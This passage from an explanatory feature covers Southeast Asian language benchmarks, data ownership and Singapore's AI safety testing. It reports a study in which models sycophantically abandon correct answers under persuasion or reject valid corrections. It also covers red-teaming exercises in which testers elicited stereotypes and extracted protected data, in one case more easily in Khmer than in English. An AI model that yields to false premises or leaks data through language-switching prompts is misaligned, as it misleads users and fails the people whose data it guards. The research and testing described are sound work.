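Chen's A\*STAR colleagues built the broadest recent test of the region's speech, though she is not a co-author. *SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97,194 samples in 11 languages and nine tasks, from transcription to finding the moment when a speaker mentions something. The researchers gave the models written instructions both in English and in the language of the recording. Results were up to 41 percentage points lower with instructions in languages such as Burmese and Tamil than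 with instructions in English. A voice assistant could therefore handle Tamil speech but still fail when a user types the request in Tamil. Emotion recognition was among the weakest tasks for all the models, including MERaLiON-2, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Even this benchmark covers all 11 languages only for transcription. Its spoken questions are in English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, but not Malay or Tamil. Automatic marking is also less reliable outside English. Liao and colleagues compared three models' marks for spoken answers with native speakers' marks, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement on the ranking. GPT-4.1 scored 0.84 with English instructions and 0.76 with instructions in Southeast Asian languages, while Qwen3-Omni fell from 0.80 to 0.37. A researcher who chose a judge only on its English results could get very unreliable marks in Thai or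 Burmese.

### Who benefits from language data?

All these tests and models depend on people to collect recordings, write questions or check labels. In describing Chen's LREC keynote, the programme chairs called language resources the "backbone" of AI, and her group's results fit that description. MERaLiON's low error rate on Singlish depends on a national speech corpus, and CRAFT found the least material for the Philippines, where its model also scored lowest.

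The conference chairs also noted particular interest in benchmarks for languages beyond English. The proceedings, edited by Piperidis and colleagues, include a Burmese benchmark co-written by Ngui and a collection of health-coaching conversations in Singlish and English.

Critics of the rush to collect local data fear that communities will supply their voices and stories, and companies will sell the resulting products back to them. Khalid Choukri, secretary general of the association behind LREC, wrote in the conference's proceedings that publishers and broadcasters want to control and earn money from data that AI developers use. Speakers of a small language usually have less power to bargain for this than a broadcaster does.

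Chen's group has released much of its work openly, including CRAFT's model and training examples, MERaLiON's weights and the cleaned speech corpus. Local researchers and schools can build on these without paying a foreign supplier, but so can any large company. Open release doesn't give the speakers a share of the profits or a say in how others use their recordings. CRAFT also drew its passages from an existing web collection, which required no contact with the people who wrote them. Neither the CRAFT paper nor the abstract of Chen's ICLR talk addresses who should own such data or how communities should benefit from it.

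## Does AI safety need local tests, and how does Chen's case fit Singapore's governance?

Chen has published little on whether AI is less safe in some languages than in others. Her fullest remarks on safety, in A\*STAR's *AI’s peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), are about models that agree with users too readily. Most of the evidence that safety varies by language comes from other researchers, some at Singapore's public agencies.

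### What Chen has said about safety

In the article, Chen called this tendency "sycophancy" and said it leads models to adopt false premises "simply because users state them". She also warned of the opposite fault, citing chatbots that rejected corrections about the current year. In law or medicine, she said, an AI that rejects valid corrections could lead to disastrous decisions.

She was discussing *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, a study she co-wrote. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) took 1,300 questions from a test of professional knowledge and 946 from a safety test, and kept half of them for training. After a model answered a question, they spent three turns arguing for a wrong answer if it had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. They tried seven styles of argument, including simple repetition, logic, expert opinion and appeals to emotion, and asked the original question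 again after each turn.

| Model and type of question | Correct at first | Correct after misleading arguments | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 55.9 | 27.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 85.2 | 74.6 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 37.4 | 1.3 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 72.0 | 4.2 | 71.7 |
| Llama after training, knowledge | 37.5 | 9.9 | 89.4 |
| Llama after training, safety | 89.0 | 76.5 | 70.3 |

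*Per cent. The last column is the share of wrong answers that the model corrected.*

GPT-4o gave up about half of its correct answers on knowledge questions but only an eighth on safety questions, where it also rejected most valid corrections. The researchers then trained Llama on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, some rewarding it for resisting a false claim and others for accepting a true one. A\*STAR reports a jump from 4.21 to 76.54 per cent without mentioning that it applies only to safety questions. On knowledge questions, the trained model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its correct answers. The test questions and arguments also closely resembled the training material, so the gain may be smaller with real users.

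Newer versions of three open models gave in more often on safety questions than older versions did. Chen attributed the trend to developers favouring helpfulness over truth and safety, but the paper suggests this only as a possible cause.

The paper supports testing models over a whole conversation. But its examples are in English and its main results don't compare languages, so it doesn't show whether a model gives in sooner in Malay than in English.

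Chen's other recent papers deal with fairness and culture. For one, according to A\*STAR, she and her co-authors made 4,100 versions of 100 neutral résumés, using subtle cues to vary ethnicity and gender. The 18 models they tested inferred these traits from details irrelevant to the job and treated candidates differently. A\*STAR's summaries of her papers at the two main language-processing conferences of 2026 don't describe any comparison of harmful output across languages. The published descriptions of her 2026 keynotes are too brief to show whether she discussed the subject.

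### Which languages do safety researchers study?

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. They searched the main language-processing conferences and workshops for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", removed the 28 per cent that weren't about the safety of language models, and recorded which languages the rest covered. English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese came second but appeared about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers didn't name the language they studied.

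These figures measure researchers' attention, not how safe any model is. But the review also includes older test results that show how an average can hide a low score in one language. ChatGPT had an average harmlessness score of 85.6 across ten languages, ahead of Google's PaLM-2 with 82.2. ChatGPT's lowest score, however, was 62.6, in Bengali, while PaLM-2 scored at least 70.1 in every language, so a buyer who compared only the averages would have chosen the worse model for Bengali speakers.

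### How much worse is safety outside English?

RabakBench, named after a local word for "extreme", is the most detailed test of safety filters in Singapore's languages. GovTech, the government's technology agency, built it with the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and Chen is not a co-author.

Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, started with Singlish comments from web forums. They used some unchanged, rewrote others as requests to a chatbot, and had language models generate further examples that existing filters misjudged. Three language models labelled the 1,341 texts by majority vote in six categories, such as hate, self-harm and insults. On a trial set of 50 texts, the models' labels agreed well with those of six human experts. Another model translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, guided by examples that language professionals had checked.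 Lorong AI, a Singapore group that hosts talks on AI, announced results for 11 filters, and the revised paper covers 13.

The score is F1, a harmonic mean like SeaEval's AC3:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags.

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
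|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

*F1 on RabakBench, per cent, for six of the 13 filters.*

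WildGuard did well in Singlish but missed almost all the harmful texts in Tamil, even though these were translations of the Singlish ones. Tamil isn't always the weakest language, since it was LlamaGuard 4's best. Qwen3Guard scored about the same in all four languages, so developers can narrow the gap.

A high score doesn't show that a filter avoids flagging harmless Singlish. Because 76.6 per cent of the texts are harmful, a filter that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 87, higher than the best average in the test. Chua and colleagues found that most filters wrongly flagged a common local exaggeration, used to express frustration, as a real risk of self-harm. They also compared WildGuard's average of 47 with its score of 86 on English tests, but those tests used different texts, so language may explain only part of the difference.

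*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap. It paired texts in seven Southeast Asian languages with English versions and tested how well 20 models, used as filters, separated harmful text from harmless text. On general prompts, the average score on a 100-point scale was 5.7 points lower in the regional languages than in English. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores.

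Culture could matter more than language. In English, GPT-4o scored 94.9 on general prompts but 65.2 on requests for material encouraging things that people in a given country shouldn't do. The two sets of prompts contain different proportions of harmful prompts, which affects the score, so the 30-point difference isn't all due to culture. In the regional languages, GPT-4o's score on those requests fell to 59.7. But it scored 98.9 in English on another set of prompts about local topics.

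The best source on tests of models' own replies, rather than of filters, is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which reports a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes and similar offices. The exercise tested two open models in ten languages, including Malay, with prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Human annotators judged 85 per cent of one model's replies acceptable, and 74 per cent of the other's. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of their English results. On privacy, they did worse in English than in several other languages. Each language had only one test run and few annotators, so small differences between languages mean little.

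The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes emerging evidence that safety training can be less effective outside English, particularly in low-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026).

### What do Singapore's programmes test?

| Instrument | What it does | Who runs or uses it | Is it binding? |
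|---|---|---|---|
| National Multimodal LLM Programme | Funds regional models and research | IMDA, AI Singapore and A\*STAR | No, it is a funding programme |
| AI Verify | Tests fairness, robustness, safety and transparency | Companies, on their own systems | No |
| Project Moonshot | Combines benchmarks with automated red teaming | Developers and compliance teams | No |
| AI Safety Institute | Does technical and policy work, including joint tests | Researchers, with government support | No, it doesn't license models |
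| Red Teaming Challenge | Tested cultural bias in 2024 and data leaks in 2026 | IMDA and partner institutes across Asia | No |
| Joint tests | Tested models in ten languages, then AI agents in nine | Safety institutes and government offices | No |

The funding programme began in 2023 with S$70 million from the National Research Foundation. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* lists two models, MERaLiON and SEA-LION, as the programme's products and AI governance research as one of its aims.

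The other instruments produce evidence or tools, and none requires a company to test a chatbot in Malay or Tamil before releasing it. In her opening speech at the International Scientific Exchange on 18 May 2026, Minister Josephine Teo described AI Verify as a way "to encourage" responsible testing (Teo, 2026). She also announced a scheme to accredit outside testers, so that companies know which ones to trust.

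Encouragement is probably not enough. In IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World*, Lee Gang, who heads an AI services company, estimated that perhaps only one provider in ten asks how to evaluate a system properly. More companies may do so if testing is easy. In one project, testing with Moonshot showed that an AI mathematics tutor was answering questions outside its subject. Lorong AI also described a pilot in which the AI Verify Foundation tested 17 uses of generative AI with 30 companies.

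The red-teaming exercise is closest to Chen's interest in culture. In November 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries tested four models for stereotypes while posing as ordinary users, and more than 300 people joined an online round in December. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) counts 1,335 successful attempts in the first round, 86 per cent of which needed only one prompt. Regional languages accounted for 69 per cent of the successes and English for 31 per cent. These percentages don't measure how often the models failed in each language, and IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced them.

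In the 2026 exercise, more than 80 participants from 14 countries tested whether simulated apps would leak protected data. IMDA's early summary, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), describes one participant who took over an hour to extract data from an app in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. That is a single case, but the later report also found more pronounced weaknesses in regional languages, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*.

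Singapore also ran the main tests in the joint exercises. The exercise after the ten-language one tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that Singapore again used Moonshot, while France and Korea ran their own variations. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no later published exercise as of November 2026.

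### Where does Chen's work connect?

Chen holds several of the funding programme's grants and leads research for MERaLiON, according to A\*STAR Research. The programme also funded the persuasion study, through grants that Tan and colleagues credit to AI Singapore, IMDA and A\*STAR. Roy Ka-Wei Lee, one of her co-authors on that study, also co-wrote RabakBench. Chen also lists a fellowship with GovTech, but this doesn't make her a contributor to the benchmark.

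Chen and the testing programmes both support multilingual testing, but she has no documented role in them. She isn't among the contributors named in the ten-language test. IMDA's 2026 article on multicultural safety quotes Lam Kwok Yan, who directs the national Digital Trust Centre, and Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs the AI institute at the National University of Singapore, but not Chen. Kankanhalli said that training isn't uniform across languages and that mixing languages can get past guardrails, which is close to Chen's case for multilingual testing. Her early work may have influenced Singapore's approach, but nothing published shows that it did.

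### Should culture come before language?

Lam recommends first testing, in a language the testers know well, whether a model's answers are culturally acceptable, and then testing how the model performs in other languages. If testers do both at once and the model gives an offensive answer in Thai, the cause could be poor Thai or a failure to account for a Thai norm.

SeaEval separates the two in a similar way. Its Singapore questions are in English, and its consistency questions leave out local knowledge. But it tests knowledge rather than acceptability, and a model could pass both parts and still fail when a Malay speaker asks about a local custom. *SEA-SafeguardBench* has each prompt in both English and a regional language, which allows the comparison Lam wants. Chen has since co-written a paper on MMAC, a cultural benchmark that, according to A\*STAR's *7 Papers Accepted at ACL 2026*, also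 checks consistency across languages.

Lam's order works well for a norm that testers can state in English, such as whether criticism of a monarchy causes offence, but less well when the risk depends on the wording. For slang and mixed speech, the local-language test has to come first, because putting the Singlish exaggeration or "kopi C" into plain English would spoil the test.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

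IMDA describes itself as wearing three "hats": economic developer, regulator and promoter of digital inclusion. It wants Singapore's AI industry to grow while it also helps to define the tests. AI Singapore's position is more awkward. It makes SEA-LION, one of the four models in the 2024 red-teaming exercise, and as Singapore's partner institute it helped to choose the experts for that exercise. It also co-wrote *SEA-SafeguardBench*, which includes a SEA-LION model. Google co-wrote that benchmark too, and its own models are in it, so this overlap of roles isn't confined to the state.

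None of this shows that anyone adjusted a result. The red teamers didn't know which model they were testing, and others can repeat the tests because much of the material is public. There is also a practical case for public funding, since companies have little reason to pay for tests in languages with few customers.

The choice of what to test is harder to check. In the red-teaming exercise, experts from each country chose its three main concerns about bias. The Indian experts added caste and the South Korean experts added physical appearance, both of which a test imported from elsewhere could easily have missed. The list of categories also included sexual orientation and disability, but no country's experts put either in their top three, so people who face prejudice on those grounds got less attention.

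Using local annotators doesn't remove disagreement about what is safe. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, four people judged each request for culturally harmful content, and the majority decided. They disagreed more about culture than about general topics. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe, for example, while others considered it unsafe. Tasawong and colleagues labelled cases without a clear majority "sensitive", but the filters can only output "safe" or "harmful". The main scores therefore count sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive replies as harmful, which hides the disagreement. The benchmark's definition of safety also requires text to suit a country's "tradition and regulation", so a filter could score higher by blocking criticism that a government has banned.

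In a 2026 paper, Chen and her co-authors tested whether models could reflect the values of different demographic groups within Singapore. GPT-4.1 did poorly, according to A\*STAR. Further training improved accuracy but widened the gaps between groups, so a model that fits "Singaporean values" better on average may still serve some Singaporeans worse than others.

Adan and colleagues distinguish countries that contribute questions or languages to a test from countries that set its rules. In the ten-language exercise, the institutes discussed the harm categories together, but Singapore wrote the annotation guide, ran the tests in all ten languages and led the analysis. Kenya annotated the Kiswahili replies, which gave its annotators real influence because human judgments overrode the automated ones. In the later test of AI agents, Kenya contributed tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead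 institutes still supplied the scoring tools. The records don't show whether Kenya wanted a larger role.

Adan and colleagues recommend that participating institutes get direct access to the models and each lead part of the work. Within Singapore, the accreditation scheme could give a similar role to testers who, in Teo's words, "are not the government". Her speech didn't specify who would define harm for these testers or which languages they would have to cover.
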